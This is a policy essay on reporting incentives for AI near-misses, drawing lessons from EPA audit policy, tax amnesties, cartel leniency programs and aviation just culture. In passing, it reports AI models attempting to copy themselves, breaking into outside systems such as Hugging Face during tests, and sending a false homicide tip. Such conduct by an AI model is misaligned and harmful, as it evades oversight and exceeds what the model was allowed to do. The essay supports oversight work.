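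Three of the 137 cases dominate the counts, with 1,493 violations among them. In one, the telephone company GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case, more than 70% still concerned reporting. The violations found through ordinary enforcement are also not a random sample, since inspectors look for serious ones. The comparison is therefore better evidence of whether the policy reaches the violations EPA cares about most than of whether companies hide their worst ones.

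Pfaff and Sanchirico's most useful explanation is the way EPA reduces the fine. If *x* is the share of the fine *F* that is punishment, a company that reports pays only the economic benefit, *F*(1 − *x*), while a company that stays silent expects to pay *pF*, where *p* is the chance of detection. Reporting is cheaper if *x* is greater than 1 − *p*. With a 5% chance of detection, punishment has to make up more than 95% of the fine. GTE met that test because it had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, and the punitive part was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. A factory that has avoided buying pollution equipment has usually saved far more, so the policy offers it a worse deal. Collecting the economic benefit removes the profit from misconduct, but it also deters reports from the companies that profited most.

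The risk of lawsuits has the same effect. Admitting to an illegal discharge may give a company's neighbors grounds to sue, while admitting to a late form that it has since filed generally does not. EPA's condition that the discovery be voluntary probably contributes too, because companies often discover excess emissions through legally required monitoring, which doesn't qualify.

Pfaff and Sanchirico had no data on what the companies left out, so they could not test their earlier suspicion that some disclose small violations to distract the regulator from large ones.

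### Later inspections and later conduct

That strategy would work only if regulators paid less attention to companies that had disclosed. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that they did. Stafford studied 2002 inspections across about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste, 325 of which had disclosed a violation in 2001. Disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection by about four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with a recent violation, the estimated chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%.

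Companies that expect an inspection are also more likely to disclose violations, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Stafford therefore used state laws that give disclosers immunity, assuming that these laws affect whether companies disclose but not whether inspectors visit. Her estimate depends on that assumption and is less certain when limited to the largest producers of waste. Even so, the effect of disclosure on inspections is large enough to make strategic disclosure a realistic possibility. A company could disclose to gain what Stafford calls an "enforcement holiday", during which it could commit more serious violations.

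She also found that a typical facility was about twice as likely to disclose in states with immunity laws as elsewhere, at roughly four in 10,000 instead of two. Laws that only kept audit documents secret had no detectable effect. Immunity therefore seems to have increased disclosure, but disclosure remained very rare, and the effect was not statistically significant among the largest producers of waste. In 2001, only about one in 1,000 of the facilities EPA regulated disclosed anything.

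Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found that regulators moved enforcement away from disclosers, but companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. On average, the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, since managers who had already decided to clean up may have been more willing to report. Some companies may also have abused the lighter treatment even if most behaved better.

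The improvement may depend on regulators continuing to watch. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports on Short's related work on several hundred facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. That work found that promises to self-police led to better compliance only under certain conditions, and that watching companies worked better than warning them. If so, a regulator that stops inspecting companies that disclose violations has less reason to trust their promises.

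Enforcement also seems to affect whether companies disclose, although the studies disagree. Stafford found more disclosure among facilities that inspectors visited often. According to Bright Law's *Self-policing regulation*, a separate study of the EPA program, *Coerced Confessions*, found that companies were more likely to disclose after recent enforcement and when they received immunity from prosecution. But *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy. It compared 551 companies that had disclosed with 551 that had not disclosed but had been caught breaking the law. Inspectors had probably visited many of the second group, which would make any effect of inspections hard to detect. I give more weight to Stafford's comparison with all regulated facilities, which does not have this problem.

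### Floods of trivial reports

These findings support the common objection that safe harbors will lead companies to overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the regulator to a prosecutor who has to respond to every confession and so has less time for serious crimes. An AI developer might file dozens of reports about missing log entries, build a reputation for openness and say nothing about a model that tried to copy itself.

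However, some reports that look trivial are useful. Many of the environmental notices that companies had failed to file exist so that local authorities know which chemicals they may face in an emergency. Small events can also reveal a pattern once someone collects enough of them, which no single developer can do for the whole industry.

Regulators can also make minor reports easy to handle. NASA first screens each aviation report for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards, and it quickly passes on reports of urgent hazards after removing names. In 2015, EPA set up an online system that automatically resolves routine disclosures of paperwork violations. An AI regulator would have far fewer reporters than either agency. Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, so even a fairly low reporting threshold might still produce a manageable number of reports.

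A high threshold also has a drawback, because it leaves the developer to decide which events are serious. OpenAI's on-call staff let their test continue after the alert of June 27, so a rule that covered only serious events would probably not have led to a report that day. A short form with a low threshold would have been more likely to produce one.

The regulator can also reduce the benefit of trivial reports by limiting immunity to the events a developer describes, so that fifty reports about log entries give no protection for a concealed escape. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that EPA try announcing, in selected areas, that disclosure will not affect the chance of an inspection. This would remove the incentive to distract the regulator with trivial reports, but it would also remove a reason to report, and Stafford warns that reduced penalties alone may not be enough. I think an AI regulator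 should accept this weaker incentive to report, since disclosers that are still under observation seem to behave better.

### One-off amnesties

Governments have used amnesties most often to collect unpaid taxes. The main worry is that people who have seen one amnesty will expect another and pay less in the meantime. In *Amazing Grace* (1990), Alm, McKee and Beck ran laboratory experiments in which participants received income, chose how much of it to declare and faced random audits. Compliance fell after an amnesty, but it rose if stricter enforcement followed. A natural explanation for the fall is that participants expected another amnesty. The stakes in such experiments are small, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Alm and Beck (1993) examined Colorado's 1985 amnesty and found no lasting change in the state's tax revenue.

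A government that repeats an amnesty can weaken the incentive to wait for the next one by raising the penalty each time. The US Internal Revenue Service ran disclosure programs for people with hidden foreign accounts in 2009, in 2011 and from 2012 to 2018. People who waited after the first program got another chance, but the main penalty rose from 20% of the highest account balance to 25% and then to 27.5%. About 56,000 taxpayers used these programs and paid $11.1 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. Fear of discovery also helped, because the Swiss bank UBS had agreed in early 2009 to give the US government the names of some of its American clients.

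Developers hold years of test logs that they have never searched for near-misses, and they may fear what a search would reveal. A government could offer a narrower amnesty, promising not to penalize any event that took place before a certain date if the developer reported it within, say, six months. Because those tests are already over, the offer could not make anyone run them less carefully. Developers might take less care in future tests only if they expected another amnesty, and a standing rule with stiffer penalties for later concealment would reduce that risk. Reporting would also embarrass a developer less if several others were reporting old events at the same time.

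### The stopped copy under these rules

Several of these conditions would be obstacles for the developer that stopped the copy. It might not even face a penalty that could be waived, since US law in 2026 did not clearly prohibit what happened. An offer of immunity for "violations" could then discourage a report, because accepting it might look like admitting to a violation. EPA partly avoids this problem by accepting disclosures of violations that "may have" occurred. An AI safe harbor would work better if it covered the event itself, whether or not the event broke a rule.

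Timing is harder. Suppose the staff stop the copy but need six weeks to understand why it took them forty minutes. Under EPA's rule, the 21 days begin as soon as anyone working for the company has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That period would therefore start the day they stopped the copy and end three weeks before they had an explanation, and the FAA's ten days would end even earlier.

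Starting the clock when a developer first suspects a near-miss, rather than when it understands the event, keeps it from extending the deadline by investigating slowly. EPA accordingly advises companies that are in doubt to disclose and let the authorities decide. But a report in the first week might be wrong about the cause, and a developer could worry that it would lose its immunity if its account was incomplete. The simplest solution is to ask for a short notice within days, saying, for example, that a model had begun copying itself and that staff had stopped it, and then a full explanation by an agreed date. EPA already lets companies that expect to miss its deadline arrange terms beforehand. An honest mistake in the notice should not cancel the immunity.

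The choice of starting point matters even more for events that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic learned of its model's false homicide tip 72 days after the event and told the police nine or ten days later. Anthropic would have been in time under EPA's rule. The FAA also counts from the date when a person should have known, so a regulator could argue that the ten days had run out in July. A "should have known" test gives developers a reason to watch their models closely, but also means that a developer searching old logs may find only events too old to qualify. EPA's starting point is better for a safe harbor meant to encourage such searches.

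EPA excludes violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment. This exclusion suits near-misses poorly because many of them fit that description. A cautious lawyer could tell the developer that the stopped copy does not qualify, even though EPA has seldom refused anyone on that ground. The FAA excludes accidents but accepts reports of near collisions in the air. An AI safe harbor should likewise base its exclusions on actual harm rather than possible harm.

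If the developer reported the stopped copy and a newer model tried the same thing a year later, an EPA-style rule against repetition would also deny protection for the second report, because the first event would count against the developer even though it had received relief. Yet the second report would be especially valuable, since it would show that the repair had failed or had not carried over to the new model. A regulator could instead base protection on whether the developer had made the repairs it promised after the first event.

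Finally, the law may require the developer to report. The White House said in October 2026 that notification was "not optional". If a binding rule required it, a safe harbor that covered only voluntary reports would have nothing to protect. EPA applies its voluntariness condition to how a company discovers a violation, so the company can still qualify if the law then requires it to report, provided that it meets any shorter legal deadline. Immunity in such cases rewards a company for doing what it had to do anyway, but it also gives the company a reason to obey a duty that is very hard to enforce when only a few employees know about an event.

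EPA's solution fails if the law also requires the monitoring. Suppose a government followed the example of American power plants and made developers log their tests and review the logs. If the developer learned of the stopped copy through such a review, EPA's rule would deny it any relief because the law had required the review. A government that wanted both compulsory monitoring and a safe harbor would have to stop requiring that near-misses be discovered voluntarily, and rely on the deadline to exclude companies that confess only when caught.

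## Leniency for the first to report: lessons from cartel enforcement

A deadline gives a developer little reason to hurry if nobody else is likely to report the event. Competition authorities, which enforce laws against price-fixing, offer immunity to the first company that confesses and pursue the others. This can make companies hurry to confess even when inspectors know nothing about the cartel.

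A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to raise prices, rig bids or divide up customers. No court will enforce such an agreement, so members have to trust each other not to undercut the agreed price or go to the authorities. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) describes a laboratory game in which two firms earn 100 points each in a round of ordinary competition and 180 each if they fix the most profitable price. If one firm secretly undercuts the other, it can earn 296 and leave its partner with 20.

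### How the American and European programs work

The US Justice Department introduced leniency for cartels in 1978. At first, only companies that came forward before an investigation could qualify, and prosecutors could refuse leniency even then. In 1993, the department made leniency automatic for the first company to meet its conditions before an investigation, and opened the program to companies that confess after one has started. By 2001, it was reporting more than ten times as many applications as before the 1993 changes. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* calls what followed a "leniency revolution", in which confessions replaced complaints, audits and surprise inspections as the normal way to find cartels.

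The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* contains the current leniency rules. A company qualifies for "Type A" leniency if it reports before the department has opened an investigation or heard about the conspiracy from anyone else. It then faces no criminal charges, and neither do its current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate. Once an investigation has begun, a company can apply for "Type B" leniency if it is the first to qualify and the department does not yet have evidence likely to convict it. Under Type B, the department decides whether to protect the staff also.

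Under either type, the company must report promptly after discovering the conspiracy, confess fully, cooperate until the investigation ends and do its best to compensate the victims. A company that coerced others into the cartel, or clearly led it, does not qualify for leniency. *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility* (Price and Burnham, 2022) describes the first changes to the policy since 1993, which revised the conditions on reporting, repairing harm and improving compliance.

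A company rarely has all the facts on the day it finds a cartel, so the department lets it reserve its place with a "marker". To get one, the company's lawyer names the client and the industry and describes in general terms what the company has found. While the marker lasts, the company investigates, and no other member of the conspiracy can get one. The company then receives a conditional leniency letter and later a final one, normally after any prosecutions are over. Of 38 jurisdictions that OECD (2025) surveyed, 35 use markers. Markers are a working precedent for the short notice that would suit a developer that has stopped a dangerous test but cannot yet explain it.

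The European Commission also gives full immunity to the first company, but it reduces fines for later applicants too. It cuts the fine by 30 to 50% for the next company whose evidence adds significant value, by 20 to 30% for the one after that, and by up to 20% for the rest. The US program offers later applicants nothing, although prosecutors can ask a court for a lower sentence for those that cooperate.

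Authorities enforce the duty to cooperate. Half of the jurisdictions in the OECD survey had refused or withdrawn immunity in the previous five years. South Korea, for instance, turned down a poultry producer that applied for leniency while denying part of the conduct and disputing the evidence. Sweden refused immunity to a company that applied only after investigators had compelled it to provide information, but Sweden halved the fine it was seeking because the company had helped.

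### Why only the first report earns immunity

Suppose two firms in Bigoni and colleagues' game have fixed prices, and each expects 80 points of extra profit from one more round. If both stay silent, the authority has a 10% chance of catching them and fining each 200 points, so each gains 80 − 20 = 60 on average. If only one reports, the cartel ends, the reporter pays nothing and its partner pays 200. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each loses 100 on average.

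| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays silent** | A gains 60, B gains 60 | A loses 200, B loses nothing |
| **Firm A reports** | A loses nothing, B loses 200 | A loses 100, B loses 100 |

If Firm A is sure that B will stay silent, it should stay silent too, because silence earns it 60 points and reporting earns it none. If the chance that B reports is above 37.5%, A should report quickly, even though both firms would be better off if neither did. If the cartel has no future profits left to protect, A should report whatever B does.

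Firms race to confess only if the second to do so loses something. If the authority forgave every firm that confessed, A could safely stay silent until B confessed, then confess too. A 50% discount for the second firm raises the break-even point from 37.5% to about 55%. The European discounts therefore bring in corroborating evidence but make firms slower to confess.

A larger fine has the opposite effect. Suppose the fine is 1,000 points and the chance of detection is only 2%, so the expected fine from detection is still 20. Firm A should now report if it sees more than about an 11% chance that B will, because A would lose much more than before if B reported first.

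### What the evidence shows

A rise in confessions does not prove that leniency reduces price-fixing, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how cartels form and how authorities discover them. The model predicts that discoveries should jump at first if a policy improves detection, then fall below their original level if it also deters new cartels. Miller tested these predictions against every US cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years from 1985, and the pattern around the 1993 leniency reform was consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

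This evidence is indirect, since other changes in the economy or in enforcement could also have affected the number of discoveries. The European results are weaker. Bigoni and colleagues cite a study by Brenner that found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced its first leniency program in 1996.

Experiments avoid the counting problem because the researchers see every cartel. Bigoni and colleagues had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play the pricing game in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Two players formed a cartel if both agreed to discuss prices. Each could secretly report the cartel after setting a price but before seeing the partner's. The table compares the four main sets of rules.

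| Rules | Players who tried to form a cartel when not in one | Share of the time a cartel existed | Cartel rounds that ended in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law against cartels | 84% | 96% | – |
| Fines only | 57% | 58% | 9% |
| Fines, with immunity for a sole reporter | 38% | 26% | 51% |
| Fines, with the partner's fine paid to a sole reporter | 48% | 23% | 94% |

Players used immunity much as the theory predicts. With leniency, about 70% of those who undercut their partner also reported the cartel in the same round, while almost nobody did under fines alone. Leniency also left lasting distrust. Close to 40% of convicted pairs re-formed their cartel immediately under fines alone, but few did under leniency.

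*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up by the same team with 256 students in Rome, separated fear of the authority from fear of the partner. In one version, the authority never detected cartels, but a player whose partner reported the cartel was fined 1,000 points. The rate of attempts to form cartels was nearly 50 percentage points lower than with no law, and about 26 percentage points lower than under the same fine without leniency. Raising the chance of detection from zero to 2% made no significant difference under leniency, though it reduced attempts by 16 percentage points under fines alone. When a partner can report, fear of betrayal can apparently provide most of the deterrence that inspections otherwise would.

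Leniency was less effective at keeping prices down, which is what competition law is meant to do. In the Rome sessions, the average price inside a cartel was 4.9 with no law and 5.7 under the original leniency rules. With the 1,000-point fine and no outside detection, it rose to 7.9, close to the most profitable price of 9. Although very few cartels formed under those rules, the average price across all rounds was still higher than with no law. The pairs that still colluded either trusted each other or knew how badly a betrayal would end.

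Economists had already shown in theory that leniency can strengthen cartels. Motta and Polo (2003) pointed out that lower fines for confessors also lower the expected cost of joining a cartel, although they make prosecution easier for an authority with few resources. Chen and Harrington found in numerical simulations that full leniency makes collusion harder, but that partial leniency can make it easier than no leniency would. Spagnolo pointed out that if reporting is cheap, members can credibly threaten to report anyone who undercuts the agreed price, which helps keep the cartel together. Similarly, in the first experiment, 29% of players whose partner had cheated them under fines alone reported the cartel, even though they had to pay the full fine themselves.

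The experiments are good evidence about the mechanism, which is what matters for AI, even though the subjects were students playing for about €25 rather than company directors facing prison. Leniency works well when someone else can report, and the secrets that survive it tend to be held by people with the least reason to fear that the others will report. A regulator that offered leniency to AI developers should likewise expect fewer concealed events overall, but a larger share of them known only to a small, loyal team.

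### The fall in applications

Companies have become less willing to confess. Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021 (Lapenta, 2023, *The future of leniency programmes*). The pandemic explains only part of this fall, because applications in the jurisdictions with data were already down 42% by 2019. Applications later recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). The latest OECD figures, which exclude the United States, show another fall of 20% in 2024. Combining the yearly changes puts applications in 2024 at a little under two-thirds of their 2015 level.

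Leniency is now a minor source of antitrust cases overall, though still a major source of cartel cases in some places. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) attributes 11% of enforcement actions in 2025 to leniency applicants, 32% to complaints and 25% to the authorities' own initiative; the origin of 29% is unknown. These figures include conduct for which companies cannot seek leniency. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* finds that confessions began all three British cartel cases in 2025 and two of the European Commission's three. In one of the Commission's cases, about car batteries, the company that confessed avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion.

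A fall in applications could mean that leniency has deterred cartels. It could also mean that authorities came to rely on confessions and investigated less, which would make it safer for cartels to stay silent. Lapenta cites research by Harrington and Chang in which leniency reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays as strong, but can increase it if confessions draw staff away from other cases. An AI regulator with a small staff would also be tempted to rely on developers' reports and investigate less.

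Private lawsuits are another possible cause, and the one most relevant to AI. Full immunity from fines does not stop a cartel's customers from suing for what they overpaid, and the authority cannot waive these collateral costs. The company that confessed may be the easiest target. It has little reason to appeal the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it sooner than against the others, and the law may hold it liable for the harm that the whole cartel caused.

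Legislators have tried to reduce those costs. In the United States, cartel victims can normally recover three times their losses, but a 2004 law limits a successful leniency applicant's liability to the actual damages from its own sales. If it overcharged customers by $10 million on those sales, it pays $10 million instead of $30 million. In return, it must help the plaintiffs with their case.

Article 6(6) of the EU's 2014 Damages Directive bars courts from ordering anyone to hand over a leniency statement in a damages case. The directive also makes an immunity recipient liable mainly to its own direct and indirect customers, and to other victims only if they cannot get full compensation from the rest of the cartel. Lapenta points out gaps in the protection, since an authority has some discretion over what it publishes in its decision, and business information loses its confidentiality with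 age. Documents that existed before the leniency statement also remain available to plaintiffs. A similar rule for AI developers would protect the explanation a developer wrote for the regulator but not its existing test logs.

Lawsuits' contribution to the decline is uncertain. Lapenta found that applications fell in most of nine EU countries that had recently made private claims easier, but in some the fall had begun before the change. Competition Policy International (2022) observes that applications also fell steeply in the United States, where such lawsuits have been common for decades. In an experiment by Bodnar and colleagues that Lapenta describes, applications dropped when damages claims became possible, but the drop was not statistically significant. Lawsuits probably discourage some confessions without explaining the whole decline.

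One proposal would free the confessing company from all damages and make the other cartel members pay them. This would not work for a typical AI near-miss, because there are no other companies to pay. If the law excused the developer, anyone its model had harmed would go uncompensated. The damages should be small when no serious harm occurred, so legislators could more easily excuse a near-miss than a cartel.

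### How an AI near-miss differs from a cartel

A race to confess requires at least two parties that can report the same wrongdoing, and a near-miss usually involves only one developer. The payoff table then loses the column in which Firm B reports, and the developer weighs what it would lose by reporting against the chance that the event comes out some other way. For the stopped copy, that chance may be very small. In the laboratory, leniency with a large fine deterred cartels even without outside detection, but the same fine without leniency had about half that effect. Bigoni and colleagues think fear of a partner is the most likely explanation for the other half, and that fear would not carry over to a developer acting alone.

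The penalties also differ. Cartel members know they are breaking the law and can expect heavy fines, and in the United States their executives can expect prison. An AI developer may face no penalty that a regulator could waive, so leniency would give it a reason to report quickly only if concealment carried a real penalty.

Later reports are also more useful in AI safety than in a cartel case. Once one member has explained how a cartel worked, the others can do little more than confirm the account. If four developers find the same flaw in their test environments, the fourth report still shows how far the flaw has spread and how a different model exploited it. A regulator that gave relief only to the first developer would discourage reports it needs.

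Finally, leniency is designed to make companies distrust each other, which is desirable among price-fixers but harmful among developers that ought to exchange warnings. Suppose one developer finds a flaw and warns another. If only the first to report gets immunity, the second developer can report the flaw before the one that shared it, which then gets no immunity. The first developer would therefore be safest if it warned nobody until it had filed its own report. A marker would shorten that delay to a day or so, and the regulator could remove most of the danger by giving equal relief to every developer that reports within, say, thirty days of the first.

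### Who else could report an AI near-miss

Developers again have a reason to race to report when someone outside their management has the evidence. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had connected it with its own test. Under a rule like Type A, OpenAI would have been too late, since the authorities could already have learned of the event from someone else. A rule like Type B would still have given it a reason to report, because Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. For AI, a regulator should therefore consider what it could already prove when the developer reported, as well as whether it had heard of the event. A breached company needs no immunity, but the possibility that it will notice the breach makes silence riskier for the developer.

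Outside evaluators are in a similar position. Irregular, the testing firm that says it told four developers about their shared problem, could also have told a regulator. But evaluators depend on developers for work, their contracts may forbid disclosure, and in a case like this one the evaluator may share the blame. They would probably be reluctant to report unless the law overrode those contracts and gave evaluators some protection of their own.

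With the stopped copy, the developer's only possible rivals to report first are its employees. Under cartel law, a person who took part in a cartel can seek leniency separately from their company if the department does not yet know about the conspiracy. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program* notes that this intentionally creates friction between a company and its culpable staff, and Anti-Corruption Report's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* counts a company's own employees among its opponents in the race for a marker.

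Even a small chance that each employee will report can change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, a developer offered full immunity would report an event only if concealing it carried more than a 12.5% chance of exposure. Suppose thirty employees know about the event and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 14%, just above the threshold, so the developer reports. If only five know, the chance is about 2.5%, and the developer stays silent. Employees who work closely together are unlikely to decide independently, so the chance that anyone on a loyal team reports could be lower.

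The best available evidence on AI whistleblowers comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases began between 1978 and 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. This supports the idea that when a developer wants to keep a secret, its employees are the people most likely to report it.

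The same cases suggest that the race would be slow and dangerous for the employee. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, which is quick for a person risking a career but far slower than the 21 days that EPA gives companies. Between 57 and 67% suffered retaliation, and the episode damaged the careers of 43 to 57%. Half first raised the problem inside the organization, though at least 83% eventually went outside it. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was continuing, so a report could still stop it. An employee who saw a model try to copy itself, and then saw colleagues fix the fault, might feel much less need to report it.

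Beri and Baker chose only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in reporting. Their sample therefore cannot show how many people knew of similar problems and said nothing, which a developer would need to know to judge its risk. They also caution that the share who sought anonymity, only 13%, is probably low because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. Their recommendations for an AI whistleblower office include anonymous reporting, a ban on retaliation, advice for people who are unsure whether a violation has occurred, and rewards.

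As confessions have declined, competition authorities have also turned to whistleblowers. Italy's authority received more than 100 whistleblower reports in the months after November 2023 and opened three cartel cases as a result, according to the OECD survey. The US Justice Department now offers whistleblowers up to 30% of a fine that exceeds $1 million. It made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026, according to A&O Shearman. Such rewards can also increase confessions, since a company has more reason to apply for leniency if it knows its staff could earn a large sum by reporting the cartel first.

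Beri and Baker would also pay AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, and would set it above the 10 to 30% that US financial regulators offer because the careers at risk are so lucrative. This works poorly for near-misses, because an employee who reports an event that carries no fine would receive nothing for the risk. A fixed payment would avoid the problem, as in Britain, where the competition authority raised its maximum reward to £250,000 in 2023. Alternatively, the government could fine developers for concealment and pay the employee from that fine. An employee at the developer that stopped the copy would then earn $4 million, or 20% of a $20 million penalty, if she reported before her employer did, and nothing if it reported first.

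A reward of that size could tempt her to go straight to the regulator without telling her managers, who might need to know at once that a test was unsafe. The regulator could prevent this by dating her claim from the day she told the company. If the company then reported within thirty days, it would keep its immunity and she would receive a smaller fixed reward. Otherwise, she could go to the regulator and claim the full amount. This would give the company a fair chance to report, and its managers would know that at least one employee stood to gain if they missed the deadline.

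## Just culture: which conduct a report should excuse

An employee who could earn a reward for reporting a near-miss may also have helped to cause it. If she expects to lose her job for what she did, she will probably leave it out of her report, even though it may be what other developers most need to know. Just culture depends on what the person did, whereas the waivers and leniency described so far depend mainly on when and how someone reports. An organization with a just culture excuses honest mistakes that its staff report, but not gross negligence, recklessness or intentional harm.

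### Reason, Marx and the substitution test

The idea of a just culture comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he presents it as a correction to the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s. Supporters of those cultures recognized that punishing people for slips does little good, because nobody intends to slip. But no-blame cultures gave managers no way to identify or deal with the few people who knowingly did dangerous things. Reason wanted organizations to first negotiate the line between culpable and blameless actions. Early experience in aviation suggested that only about 10% of the actions behind bad events were culpable, so most people could report safely once they trusted the arrangement.

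David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, brought the idea of just culture to hospitals. His *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) distinguished human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violations. The consultancy Patient Safety Solutions describes a simpler scheme with only human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior.

Marx's example of human error, in an interview with the patient safety website PSNet, is a driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behavior is choosing to do something risky without recognizing the risk, or while wrongly thinking it is justified, such as always driving a little too fast because everyone does. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk, such as by speeding past a school as the children leave. A manager following just culture would fix whatever led to the error, coach the habitual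 speeder and punish only the reckless driver.

Marx contrasts this approach with discipline based on outcomes, in which worse results bring harsher punishment. Outcome-based discipline would excuse almost every AI near-miss, since none of them caused serious harm. Under just culture, a reckless test is still reckless even if the model does not escape.

Reason devised a series of questions for judging each unsafe act. Did the person intend the harm? Had she taken drugs or alcohol? Did she knowingly break a rule, and if so, was the rule workable? The investigator then applies the substitution test by asking her peers whether someone equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If they say yes, she is probably blameless. Otherwise, the investigator checks whether poor training or selection explains the error before considering negligence.

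Reason later added a foresight test, because an innocent slip can follow from a bad choice. The test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognize as making a serious error more likely. For instance, any exhausted mechanic might misread a gauge, but the mechanic may still be at fault for working a double shift. If the employer demanded the double shift, the blame moves to the employer.

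### What European aviation law protects

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) made just culture part of EU civil aviation law. Its definition protects front-line staff from punishment for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report certain events within 72 hours. In return, governments may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they learn about only from a report. Nobody may use a report against the reporter or anyone it mentions in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Employers may not treat staff worse because of information in a report.

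These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also exclude a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", but only if it comes with a profound failure of professional responsibility and either causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary carelessness falls well short of that. The larger gaps are that national criminal law takes priority over the ban on proceedings and that injured people can still sue. Member states may extend the protection to civil and criminal cases, but they don't have to.

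### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, raised the best-known objection in *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2009). Advocates of just culture had concentrated on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct should go. Dekker argued that culpability is a judgment people make about an act, not a property of the act itself. The same event can be described as negligence, a design fault or a gap in training. Terms like "gross negligence" and "obvious risk" don't settle the question, because applying them takes judgment and most risks look obvious afterwards. The important question is who has the power to choose the description, since a manager who blames an operator, for example, does not have to examine her own decisions.

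People in the same workplace can disagree about how just it is. In *Safety Culture*, Paylor (2007) quotes a senior FAA official who said the agency's air traffic organization had a very strong safety culture. A safety official at the controllers' union said it had a "blame and punishment culture" that was getting worse.

Reason's approach is a partial answer. He accepted that some cases would always need individual judgment, and the substitution test leaves much of that judgment to the person's peers. If about nine in ten acts are blameless, most staff can predict the result no matter who decides.

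A more practical reply is to accept Dekker's point and settle in advance who will decide. *Just Culture Guidance Material* (2022), from EUROCONTROL, the organization that coordinates European air traffic, treats "who draws the line" as one of three central questions, along with the role of expertise and the protection of safety data. EU law requires employers to consult staff representatives before adopting internal rules, and each member state to name a body to hear staff complaints. But the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that 11 member states had not named one.

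Neither reply shows that the line is objective. That may not matter much for a reporting system, because someone deciding whether to report needs a predictable and reasonably neutral judge more than a theory of blame.

### What happened to reporting

Denmark removed legal protection for aviation safety reports and later restored it. In 1997, its aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports under a freedom of information law. Christensen (2007), an official at the authority, says in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. Air traffic controllers were also not reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together. They feared sanctions, especially if they were partly to blame, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

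A 2001 change in the law made reporting compulsory and made it an offense to disclose a reporter's identity. Controllers who reported within 72 hours got immunity, except for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. An employer could still retrain a controller or take her off duty, but not as a punishment. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller had immunity only if she reported it too.

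In the first year, Danish controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the previous year. Most of the increase came from kinds of events they had not reported before. The rise in reports of losses of separation, from 15 to between 40 and 50, is a fairer measure of the change in willingness to report. Pilots' reports of operational events rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity took effect together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

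A rise in reports shows that people are telling the authorities more, but not whether flying has become safer or more dangerous. Danish controllers surely did not make 65 times as many mistakes in 2002 as in the year before. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Brooker (2006), in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting*, described European reporting of air traffic incidents as patchy. A country with few reports may simply have controllers who report fewer of their incidents.

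The Danish authority's use of its reports is better evidence of a benefit. It noticed many cases of aircraft entering runways without permission, ran a campaign in autumn 2002 and traced the problem mainly to leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to nine in 2006. The rise was probably due to greater awareness, but the later fall probably reflects fewer incursions, since pilots and others were still filing about 3,700 reports a year overall. Across the EU, the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the 2014 regulation took effect, but the European Commission could not separate the regulation's contribution from that of other safety measures.

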